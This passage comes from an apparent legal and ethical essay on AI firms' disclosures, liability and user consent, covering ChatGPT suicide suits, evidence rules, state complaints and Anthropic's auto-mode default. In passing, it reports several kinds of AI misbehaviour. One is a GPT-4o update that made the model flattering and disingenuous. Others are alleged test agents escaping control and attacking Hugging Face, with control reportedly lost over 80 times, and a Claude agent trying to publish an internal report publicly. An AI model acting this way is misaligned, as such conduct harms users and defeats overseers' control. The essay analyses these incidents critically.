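OpenAI had made another relevant admission on April 29, 2025. It wrote that an update to GPT-4o had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous", partly because the company had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Each admission is strong evidence of knowledge only in cases where it came before the death:

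| Person who died | Date of death | After the April admission? | After the August admission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | April 11, 2025 | No | No |
| Amaurie Lacey | June 2, 2025 | Yes | No |
| Alice Carrier | July 2, 2025 | Yes | No |
| Austin Gordon | Autumn 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Mathias Habib | April 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Alice Carrier was a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed for her mother, alleges that Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times in 18 months and that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users about the limits of its safety features and acted with the conscious disregard needed for punitive damages.

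The lawyers for Carrier's mother cite the August post partly for its reassuring passages, in which OpenAI described how it could detect dangerous conversations and pass some to human reviewers or the police. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore had the tools to save Carrier and chose not to use them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the post also said that OpenAI referred threats against other people to the police but, for privacy reasons, did not refer cases of self-harm. The post also describes OpenAI's systems as they were eight weeks after Carrier died.

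Another quotation in the complaint is more misleading. The lawyers present Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as admitting that people use ChatGPT as a therapist and that "we haven't figured that out yet". Altman was discussing whether the law should keep such conversations confidential, on a podcast later that July. A company that speaks openly about one problem, such as confidentiality, may later have to explain that it wasn't admitting to a different one.

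Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died about eight months after the August post. His father said the family had never worried about ChatGPT and his son "wouldn't have touched it" if he had known there was a risk. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports this and the suit's allegation that ChatGPT romanticized death. If the father is right, the post did not warn this family, but it could still help them prove that OpenAI knew its safeguards could fail.

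Habib's case is one of 33 that Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing in San Francisco as of December 1, 2026. The coordinated proceeding dates from February 3, according to Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service to which strict product liability doesn't apply. Under California law, a company that developed an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

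### What happens when a company fixes the problem

When a company improves a product after someone gets hurt, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits how the injured person can use that improvement in court. If the change would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The drafters didn't want to discourage repairs, and they reasoned that a company might make one even after a pure accident.

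The protection has gaps. A plaintiff can use the measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes it, showing that a precaution was feasible. If OpenAI argued that no chatbot could track risk across a whole conversation, a plaintiff could point to the May 2026 update that OpenAI designed to do this. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury at issue, so it would not keep a September 2025 change to ChatGPT out of a case about a death in 2026.

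Rule 407 also protects repairs more clearly than investigations. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the rule does not exclude a company's analysis of what went wrong, because an analysis doesn't by itself prevent another accident. OpenAI's August post contains both a warning and some analysis. In a federal case about an earlier death, a court might exclude the warning because it came after the death, but admit the part about what OpenAI had "learned over time".

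Rule 407 would apply to the federal suit brought by the widow of one of the men killed at Florida State. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in a California state court, where section 1151 of the Evidence Code excludes evidence of later repairs only when it is offered to prove negligence or culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this section doesn't apply to strict liability, so the plaintiff could tell the jury that the company had switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox after the accident. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass manufacturer would leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to avoid giving one plaintiff evidence.

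The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product also affects what jurors may hear. If it is a product, plaintiffs with strict liability claims can probably tell jurors about later safeguards, such as the parental controls OpenAI announced after the Raines sued. If it is a service, those plaintiffs would have to rely mostly on negligence claims, and section 1151 would exclude much of this evidence.

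### The states' complaints

In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, the state cites OpenAI's own research to argue that the company knew for years that ChatGPT was dangerous but kept selling it. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model "may generate undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes" when given unsafe input. The state contrasts this warning with advertising that presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable enough to help run a large farm, and that did not mention that it makes mistakes.

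Florida also alleges that people could not reasonably avoid the harm because OpenAI made no effort to tell the public about it. This allegation and the one that relies on a public report could both be right, despite seeming inconsistent, because few consumers read technical reports. A court could decide that OpenAI's sentence was useless as a warning but good evidence that the company knew.

The quotation leaves out OpenAI's statement, in the same report, that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. An improvement of that size makes it harder to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger and did nothing, though it doesn't show that the remaining failure rate was acceptable.

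Florida's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. This is much easier to prove than the conscious disregard that California requires for punitive damages, so an old technical report could be more damaging in Florida.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. These states also cite OpenAI's admissions about a July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

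That attack is the main subject of California's own suit, which the state's Attorney General announced on November 16 in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing. The state alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring. According to the state, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and by its own account learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. California argues that the warnings show the attack was foreseeable and that the assurances were misleading.

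If these allegations are true, OpenAI's warnings make its position worse than if it had said nothing. They also couldn't have shifted any responsibility to Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the tests and could do little with a general warning about cyberattacks.

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In the introduction to its complaint, the state cites this number and accuses OpenAI of withholding details about the incidents. Another AI company could conclude that it should give regulators as little information as possible, or that giving them little is itself grounds for a lawsuit. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or what counts as losing control.

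### Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest

A disclosure can affect the company through lawsuits, but it may also change how careful the company is. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). University students estimated the value of the coins in six jars, seeing each jar briefly from a distance. Other students, the advisers, could examine each jar closely and send the estimators a suggestion.

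Estimators earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Half of the second group worked with estimators who knew about this conflict of interest. The averages, rounded to whole dollars, were:

| Adviser's incentive | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | $16 | $14 |
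| High answers, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High answers, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by another $4. The estimators discounted the advice by only about $3 more, so their answers still rose by a dollar. They were less accurate and earned less than estimators who didn't know about the advisers' conflict of interest.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount what they say, or because they feel that disclosure gives them permission to be biased. In a 2011 follow-up, they again found that disclosure could increase bias, and that people considered biased advice more acceptable if the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

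Later experiments had mixed results. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters stated their finding in the title of a 2013 paper, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and so gave better advice. In a 2019 study, Sah found that disclosure reduced bias where professional norms put the client first, as in medicine.

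None of these experiments tested companies or safety filters. A miss rate isn't a conflict of interest, and a company can't exaggerate its advice to offset a user's skepticism. A product team might still feel less pressure to delay a release once the system card mentions the problem, which would resemble the sense of permission that Cain and colleagues describe. But the 2014 result may be more relevant, because a company can usually reduce its miss rate, while the advisers in the original experiment couldn't remove their conflict. A developer that has to publish its miss rate next year has a reason to reduce it before then.

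### Measuring less or fixing less

Liability rules affect both whether a company looks for failures and whether it fixes them. Suppose a company's filter causes $10 million of harm a year and the company has to pay for all of it. Measuring the failures would cost $1 million. There is a 50 percent chance that this would reveal a $2 million fix that prevents 60 percent of the harm. Otherwise, the only fix with the same effect costs $15 million, which is more than it saves. These invented figures give different results under different rules (all amounts are in millions):

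| Rule | Cost without measuring | Expected cost with measuring | What the company does | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge makes no difference | $10 | $9 | Measures, makes the cheap fix if there is one | $7 |
| $4 penalty for knowing and not fixing | $10 | $11 | Doesn't measure | $10 |
| Publishing the failure rate removes all liability | $10 | $1 | Measures and publishes, but fixes nothing | $10 |
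| $4 penalty if it knew or should have known | $14 | $11 | Measures, makes the cheap fix if there is one | $7 |

Punishing a company only for the filter failures it knows about leads it to avoid looking for them. If disclosure always excuses the company, it will measure the failures without fixing them. The harm is $10 million in both cases, but in the second, users at least learn the failure rate.

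Juries may punish a company for rejecting a $15 million fix that would prevent $6 million of harm, though in principle a court shouldn't. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Kip Viscusi (2000) gave several hundred jury-eligible people descriptions of companies that had decided against a safety improvement. Participants tended to punish a company more severely if it had compared the improvement's cost with the lives it would save. A plaintiff's lawyer could present Anthropic's comparison of its filter's two stages as the same sort of analysis.

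Existing law partly protects against deliberate ignorance. California's strict liability cases count "knowable" dangers, and Florida's definition of willfulness includes what a company should have known. California's rule for punitive damages is closer to the second row of the table. Companies have other reasons to measure failures, such as attracting business customers and improving the product. Anthropic published its 17 percent miss rate although it could have kept it private.

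Admitting a failure may not increase a company's legal costs. The University of Michigan's hospitals adopted a policy of telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, so malpractice claims may have been falling elsewhere too. The hospitals also paid the people they had harmed, so the result may not apply to a company that only publishes its filter's miss rate.

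### Trading disclosure for legal protection

Some proposals would reward disclosure directly. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their system to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the instructions that govern the model's behavior, document known limitations and failure modes, and keep all this up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or willful misconduct. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

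The bill extends the idea behind the learned intermediary rule, under which a drug company can warn the doctor instead of the patient. The bill wouldn't affect the ChatGPT suicide cases, because nobody was using the chatbot for professional work. Its main weakness is that it requires developers to describe failures but doesn't limit how often they may occur. A developer with a high but well-documented failure rate could get the same protection as one with a low rate, as in the third row of the table. Because professionals would remain liable to their clients, they would still have a reason to choose safer systems, but only if they could compare the documented failures.

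Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that governments license private bodies to certify that AI developers meet a safety standard. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse their models. SB 813, a California bill with a similar structure, did not pass in 2025.

A developer that can choose its certifier may choose a lenient one. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a similar problem with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check their work, the auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also reduced their pollution. This suggests that a certification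 scheme should not let developers choose and pay their own certifiers.

Another approach protects safety reports without exempting companies from liability. American pilots who report an accidental rule violation to NASA's safety reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Federal law also bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, and a 2005 law gives similar protection to many safety analyses that hospitals share with patient safety organizations. Injured people can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

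| Proposal | What the developer provides | What it gets in return | What an injured person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Public documentation of limits and failures | Immunity when professionals use the system | Most claims against the developer |
| Ball's certification | Compliance with a private body's standard | Protection when others misuse the model | Claims against the developer for that misuse |
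| Protected reporting | Reports of incidents and near misses | Courts can't use the reports as evidence | Some of the evidence |

Protected reporting comes closest to the first row of the incentive table, where the company measures its failures and still has a reason to fix them. But it works partly by keeping reports from the public. Protection that covered all of a company's internal safety analyses would have hidden the findings that Sherr-Una Booker used against Bard. A narrower version could protect incident reports made promptly to a regulator while leaving failure rates, test results and release decisions open to the courts.

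## What it takes to consent to a known risk of failure

Under the RISE Act, a professional who relied on a well-documented AI system would usually have to bear the cost of its errors. Such rules rest on the idea that someone who knows about a risk and goes ahead has accepted it. Philosophers and judges have examined that idea in cases of waste removal, surgery and sport, and many conclude that knowing about a risk isn't enough to make a person responsible for it.

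### The town that moved its waste

In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), the American philosopher Thomas Scanlon imagines town officials who have to dig up hazardous waste near some houses and move it before it seeps into the water supply. The digging will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people. The officials fence off the old and new sites, wet down the waste, cover the trucks, work when few people are around and warn everyone to stay indoors. A few people get hurt anyway, including a man who never hears the warnings and goes for his usual walk, and a woman who hears them, gets curious, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence.

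Most people would say the woman has less to complain about than the man. One explanation, which Scanlon calls the Forfeiture View, is that she knowingly passed up a chance to avoid the harm and so gave up her right to complain. The legal maxim for this is *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning no wrong is done to someone who consents.

Scanlon rejects this explanation. He thinks whether she can complain depends on how good a position the officials put her in. People want warnings because they want control over whether they run a risk, and she had that control along with all the other protections. The officials had therefore done enough for her, whatever she then decided. Scanlon supports this with the example of a man who hears the warning, forgets it and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. He never decided to take a risk, but Scanlon thinks he can't complain either, provided the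 officials did enough to warn and protect him.

On Scanlon's account, a warning is one precaution among several, and it can't make up for others that the officials could reasonably have taken but didn't. People know that they sometimes choose badly or forget things, so they can reasonably want some protection from their own mistakes.

Suppose the officials own truck covers that would take ten minutes to fit, but nobody fits them. The forgetful man breathes in dust that the covers would have held back. He got the same warning as before, but now he has a good complaint, because the officials could easily have protected him. The woman's position hardly changes, since covers on the trucks wouldn't have helped her at the excavation site. A skipped precaution supports a complaint only if it would have prevented or reduced that person's injury.

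A defender of the Forfeiture View could agree about the covers. Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), suggests that a sensible version of the view would let people complain if there was no good reason for their choice to carry the risk in the first place. The disagreement is about precautions that cost something. Voorhoeve imagines that the officials can choose among three policies and can predict that each will leave one resident hurt:

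| Policy | Walker, who goes out if nobody warns him | Curious, whom an ordinary warning tempts to visit the site |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone: an ordinary warning reaches every resident | Stays healthy | Gets the warning, goes anyway, develops severe emphysema |
| Vivid Warning: a more frightening warning misses a few residents | Gets no warning, suffers equally severe harm | Stays healthy |
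| Low Emissions: a cover over the dig makes exposure much less harmful, but the warning misses a few residents | Gets no warning, coughs for a week | Stays healthy |

Voorhoeve prefers Inform Everyone to Vivid Warning because Curious at least had a real chance to avoid the harm. But he prefers Low Emissions, which gives Walker a week-long cough, to Inform Everyone, which leaves Curious with emphysema. The Forfeiture View implies the reverse ranking, because Walker could complain about the cough but Curious could not complain about the emphysema. It seems wrong to let someone develop emphysema to spare someone else a week of coughing just because the first person was warned.

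An AI company with a limited safety budget could face a similar choice. It could spend the money on making sure every user reads about the filter's miss rate, or on building a feature that saves a copy of each file before an agent deletes it. The second option might leave more users uninformed, but users would lose much less when the filter failed.

Voorhoeve also criticizes Scanlon's treatment of the curious woman. The warning did her no good, because it drew her to the site. Scanlon replies in a later book, *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), that warnings are valuable to people in general. Voorhoeve thinks officials who can predict how residents will react should use that knowledge. So should AI companies, which often have data on how users respond to warnings. Anthropic, for example, knows that paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands it showed them, so it can't assume that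 a permission prompt gives most people effective control.

### What consent requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats informed consent as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. For consent to be informed, the company or doctor must disclose the relevant facts and the person must understand them. The entry also sets out a longer list from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which includes a recommendation, a decision and an authorization. On their account, a person therefore has to approve the plan, not just fail to object.

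Disclosure often doesn't lead to understanding. In medical trials, many participants don't grasp that they might get a placebo, even after researchers explain it in plain language. Listing more risks on a consent form can make it too long to understand. Some philosophers therefore argue that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, and that a person who ignores a good explanation can still give valid consent. A company with millions of users can hardly check what each one understands, so it would have to rely on some version of this argument. But the argument doesn't cover users who never had the opportunity, such as ChatGPT users who never saw OpenAI's August 2025 post.

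In *How to rethink informed consent* (2007), the British philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill criticize the common habit of treating information as a substance that flows from one person to another. That picture draws attention to the content of a message and away from the act of telling somebody something. A company that thinks this way may regard its job as done once it has put an accurate figure in a system card. Manson and O'Neill would ask who told whom, and whether the listener could understand.

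*Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes consent as a limited waiver. A patient who agrees to an appendectomy waives the right not to be cut open, but only for that purpose. Similarly, a developer who turns on auto mode gives up the chance to approve each command, but does not thereby give up any claim to a carefully built filter.

People can also consent without understanding everything if they have good reason to trust the explanation. According to *Medicine is Patriarchal, But Alternative Medicine is Not the Answer*, O'Neill suggested in 2003 that patients should be able to get more detail on whatever they are told and judge for themselves whether anyone is deceiving them. But preventing deception may not be enough. Most people would expect a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk to explain it again, even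 if the first explanation was honest and clear. A company that learns from its own research that users misread a warning seems to have a similar duty.

### Which risks a patient has to hear about

Decades of court rulings on how much doctors must tell patients are a useful guide to what a person needs to know before accepting a risk. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a classic American case decided by the D.C. Circuit, a surgeon, William Spence, had recommended a back operation for a young man, Jerry Canterbury, who ended up partly paralyzed. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied, "Not any more than any other operation." *Informed consent and its implications* (1975) reports that Spence later put the risk of paralysis at about 1 percent and called it very slight.

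The court thought the risk was large enough to require disclosure. It also refused to let doctors set the standard for disclosure. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Canterbury v Spence* quotes its reason, that it is "the prerogative of the patient, not the physician" to decide where the patient's interests lie. A doctor must therefore disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding about the treatment.

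A much smaller risk can matter more to a particular person. Maree Whitaker, the patient in the High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), had been almost blind in her right eye since she was nine. Christopher Rogers operated on that eye with proper skill, but she developed an inflammation that destroyed the sight in her left eye. This happens about once in 14,000 such operations. She had questioned Rogers "incessantly" and had asked whether something could cover her good eye during surgery. But she never asked whether an operation on one eye could affect the other, and Rogers said it hadn't occurred to him to mention the risk.

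The High Court ruled for Whitaker. It held that a doctor must disclose material risks, and that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it. A risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. An AI company sometimes has that kind of knowledge. Its chatbot may have a record of a user's suicide attempt, or its coding agent may be able to detect that a user's folder holds a live customer database. A warning that is adequate for the average user may not be adequate for either of these users.

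In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered a risk about 1,300 times as large as Whitaker's. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was expecting a large baby, faced a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention it because she considered the chance of serious injury to the baby very small and thought most women who heard about dystocia would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was against their interests. Shoulder dystocia did occur, and Montgomery's son was born with severe disabilities.

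The court held that the doctor should have told her. If most patients would choose differently after hearing about a risk, that is a good reason to disclose it. An AI company that withheld a failure rate because users might turn the feature off would be making the same mistake as the doctor.

The judges wrote that the importance of a risk "cannot be reduced to percentages". It also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit and what the alternatives are. They added that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature on a form. Patients should not have to ask the right question to learn of a risk, since those who know least about it are the least able to ask.

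*Montgomery* also contains an argument for shifting some responsibility. The court wanted the law to treat patients, as far as possible, as adults who can accept responsibility for risks to their own lives and live with the results. But it thought the doctor must first disclose the risks and alternatives.

Sometimes a patient needs figures for a particular surgeon. In the case behind *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 1996), neurosurgeon Richard Kokemoor told Donna Johnson that clipping an aneurysm in her brain carried a 2 percent risk of death or serious impairment. The operation left her unable to walk. Her experts testified that the risk for comparable aneurysms was 10.7 percent even with one of the world's best surgeons, and would be between 20 and 30 percent with someone of Kokemoor's limited experience. Kokemoor's experts said 5 to 10 percent. He had operated on that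 type of aneurysm only twice, but Johnson's witnesses said he had told her he had done so "dozens" of times.

Kokemoor argued that doctors should have to disclose only the risks of a treatment, not the risks of having a particular doctor perform it. The court disagreed. It allowed the jury to hear about his experience, the comparison with other surgeons and the availability of better-equipped centers, such as the Mayo Clinic 90 miles away. (Wisconsin's legislature has since moved to a standard based on what a reasonable physician would disclose.)

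Kokemoor said the 2 percent risk he quoted was for aneurysm surgery in general, and he had also said that the location of Johnson's aneurysm made surgery riskier. A company makes the same mistake when it quotes a failure rate measured with safeguards that its own product lacks.

Patients don't always have a right to numbers, however. Miklos Arato had pancreatic cancer, and his doctors knew that very few patients with the disease live for five years, but they didn't give him the statistics. After he died, his family sued, arguing that had he known them, he would have refused the treatment and put his business affairs in order. In *Arato v. Avedon* (1993), the California Supreme Court refused to rule that doctors must always disclose life expectancy figures, partly because statistics about a group are an unreliable guide to what will happen to one patient. It held that whether the doctors had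 disclosed enough was a question for the jury, which had sided with them.

*Arato* gives some support to a company that describes a failure in words and leaves out the rate. But Arato's doctors had seen him about 70 times in a year, had told him that most people with the disease die of it, and could judge how much he wanted to know. A company that publishes one notice for everybody has much less reason to think that a description without the rate is enough. The figures Arato's doctors left out were also about a disease they hadn't caused, while a miss rate describes a product the company built.

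### Accepting a risk without accepting carelessness

Whitaker's surgeon made no mistake in the operation itself. If he had warned her of the risk and she had gone ahead, she would have borne the loss, because the risk was there however carefully he worked. But consent to surgery doesn't cover risks the surgeon adds through carelessness, such as by operating drunk.

American courts make a similar distinction under the doctrine of assumption of risk. In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a case about a finger injury in a casual game of touch football, the California Supreme Court separated two situations. In the first, the risk is an inherent part of the activity and other participants have no duty to remove it, so a player hurt in an ordinary collision has no claim. In the second, the defendant broke a duty, but the plaintiff knew of the danger and went ahead. That decision can reduce the plaintiff's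 compensation but doesn't automatically eliminate the claim.

Suppose a filter misses 17 of 100 dangerous actions, and a reasonable alternative design would have missed only 10 of those 17. A user who knew the miss rate might fairly bear the loss from those 10. The company should have prevented the other 7, so the user's knowledge would at most reduce what the company owes for them. The published miss rate doesn't show which group a particular miss belongs to. To find out, someone would have to test whether the alternative filter blocks the action that caused the harm. *Knight* concerned sport, and courts may not extend its distinction to software, but the distinction makes moral sense in both settings.

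Contracts sometimes ask people to accept carelessness explicitly. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a patient named Hugo Tunkl had to sign a form on entering a university hospital, giving up any claim for negligence by its staff. The California Supreme Court held that the form was invalid because hospital care affects the public interest. It listed features that make such waivers suspect, though a case doesn't need all of them:

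- The business is of a kind that the public thinks suitable for regulation.
- The service is very important, and often a practical necessity.
- The business offers the service to any member of the public who meets certain standards.
- It has much more bargaining power than the customer.
- It uses a standard contract, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence.
- The customer or their property is under its control and exposed to its carelessness.

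OpenAI's "at your sole risk" clause clearly has some of these features. ChatGPT is open to almost anyone, and users can't negotiate the terms or pay extra to keep their right to sue over negligence. It is less clear whether a chatbot is a practical necessity or whether its users are under the company's control. California courts have generally upheld waivers for gyms and ski slopes, which people can easily do without. A court might therefore treat the clause differently for someone asking for a recipe and someone using ChatGPT in place of a therapist. The California Supreme Court held in 2007 that even a valid waiver of ordinary negligence generally can't cover gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care.

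### People who have little choice

Many people use a chatbot for emotional support because they can't afford a therapist or find one with open appointments. It is hard to say whether they use it voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a poor patient who can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial. If having no decent alternative made consent invalid, a rich patient whose only hope was a drug with terrible side effects couldn't consent to it either, which seems absurd. One response is that consent is invalid only when the person making the offer has unfairly removed the alternatives. This would invalidate consent given to a robber who demands "your money or your life," but not consent given to a researcher who offers a new drug.

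By that test, a lonely person can consent to use a chatbot, because it gives them another option. But the company still decides how the chatbot is designed. If the company could cheaply make it safer, the user's lack of alternatives is a reason to expect more care from the company.

A Claude Code administrator can set the default mode for a whole organization, and Anthropic reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees this way. An employee who expects to be judged on speed may not feel free to switch back to slower manual checks. If that employee's agent then deletes a database, the employer is a better candidate for responsibility than the employee, because it knew of the risk and chose the setting.

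### Minors and people in crisis

Scanlon argues in his 1998 book that a long-term contract shouldn't bind a fourteen-year-old who signed it without an adult's guidance, because although many fourteen-year-olds would choose wisely, too many would not. Voorhoeve suggests that a defender of the Forfeiture View would instead say that people of that age usually lack the experience and self-control that make it fair to expect them to look out for themselves. Either reason would apply to a teenager who clicks through a chatbot's terms.

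Under California law, a minor can generally cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, and if the minor dies in that period, the heirs can cancel it. Courts have made exceptions for some online terms, but the rule could still weaken OpenAI's use of the "sole risk" clause against the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16. If an age-prediction system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the 15-year-old gets adult access but still lacks the capacity to accept the risks.

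An adult's capacity to consent can also change. Someone might accept a chatbot's terms in January, when they are well, and turn to it in July during a suicidal crisis. In medical ethics, consent is not permanent, and patients can usually refuse a treatment they have agreed to many times before. A person in crisis may be unable to reconsider the terms, so the January agreement is poor evidence that they accepted the risk of a dangerous answer in July.

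Telling them in July about the risk could also do harm. Someone who has just written about suicide may not benefit from reading that the chatbot's safeguards sometimes fail. *Montgomery* allows a doctor to withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health, although the court warned against abusing this exception. A company could reasonably leave a failure rate out of a crisis conversation for the same reason, but it couldn't then argue that the user knew the rate and accepted it.

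For these users, the company may have to restrict the choice itself, for example by ending the conversation or passing it to a human. Scanlon writes that restricting people for their own good tends to seem justified under four conditions: the possible loss is very serious, the circumstances make people bad at avoiding it, they lose little by not making the choice themselves, and the tendency to choose badly is common enough that the rule doesn't brand one group as inferior. A suicidal crisis clearly meets the first two. The third is harder to meet, because some people value being able to talk about suicidal thoughts without being cut off, and a novelist may only be writing a scene. This is a reason to keep the restriction narrow, but it doesn't show that people in crisis have accepted the filter's misses.

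### People who never saw the notice

A person who consents allows someone else to do something to them. A user can accept a risk to their own files, but usually can't accept one for somebody else, such as a client whose records an agent deletes or the people shot at Florida State.

Third parties most resemble the man in Scanlon's example who took his usual walk. He has a complaint unless the officials did everything they reasonably could to protect him, including trying to warn him. An AI company often can't warn third parties because it doesn't know who they will be, so their protection has to come from the system's design and the user's care.

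A failure rate acceptable to users may be too high for others. Suppose a developer saves two hours a week by using auto mode and runs a small risk of losing data. If all the data belongs to the developer, the trade may well be sensible. If half belongs to clients, the developer gets the whole benefit while the clients bear half the risk.

### The change of default in August 2026

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, people had to turn it on. On August 7 it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code a week later. How it treated users depended on their plan and settings:

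| User | What changed on August 14 |
|---|---|
| Individual or Team user who had never set a default | Got a notice in the product, and new sessions started in auto mode |
| Individual or Team user who had chosen another default | Might get a single prompt asking whether to switch |
| Team user whose administrator had set a default | Nothing |
| Enterprise customer, or someone using Claude Code through the programming interface | Nothing yet, as auto mode remained opt-in |

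Anthropic mainly argues that the change makes most users safer. In its study, auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did, and the company reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. Anthropic also describes an incident among its own staff in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to post it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

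Nearly half of active command-line users had also weakened the manual checks by writing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broad rules while it is running, so the new default restores a check that users with those rules had removed.

The change to auto mode was only partly voluntary. Users got a notice and can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, and Anthropic told them that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". But manual approval was the old default, so people who liked approving commands by hand had no reason to set a preference. Anthropic's rule moved them to auto mode along with people who didn't care. The users it switched automatically included careful reviewers, for whom Anthropic had admitted that auto mode might be a step back.

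Bioethicists have had a similar argument about organ donation, where some countries presume consent unless a person opts out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says "presumed consent" can mean either that people who stay silent have actually agreed, which is doubtful if they never noticed the question, or that they would have agreed if asked. The second is probably true of most Claude Code users, given how many had already turned off prompts, but probably false of many careful reviewers.

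A default can also be justified without consent, if it does enough good and people can easily leave it. This is the better defense of Anthropic's decision. Some mode has to be the default, and few users had chosen manual approval either. If auto mode is safer for most people, making it the default is a precaution, like covering the trucks. But Anthropic would then have made the choice for users, so it couldn't fairly argue that a user who never noticed the change had accepted the filter's misses.

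The same reasoning makes Anthropic's evidence very important, but the figures it published in August cover only Claude Code. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. Anthropic says it used its tests to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but the August figures don't show how someone using an agent for email or shopping would fare.

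Large customers also got more time. Anthropic kept auto mode opt-in for them at first so that their administrators could review the change, and it promised Enterprise administrators notice before switching them. The extra time has a practical purpose, since an administrator may be responsible for thousands of people and complicated systems, but a freelancer with no security team may need it at least as much.

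### Blaming the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who may be blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, for which the pilots received much of the blame. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice.

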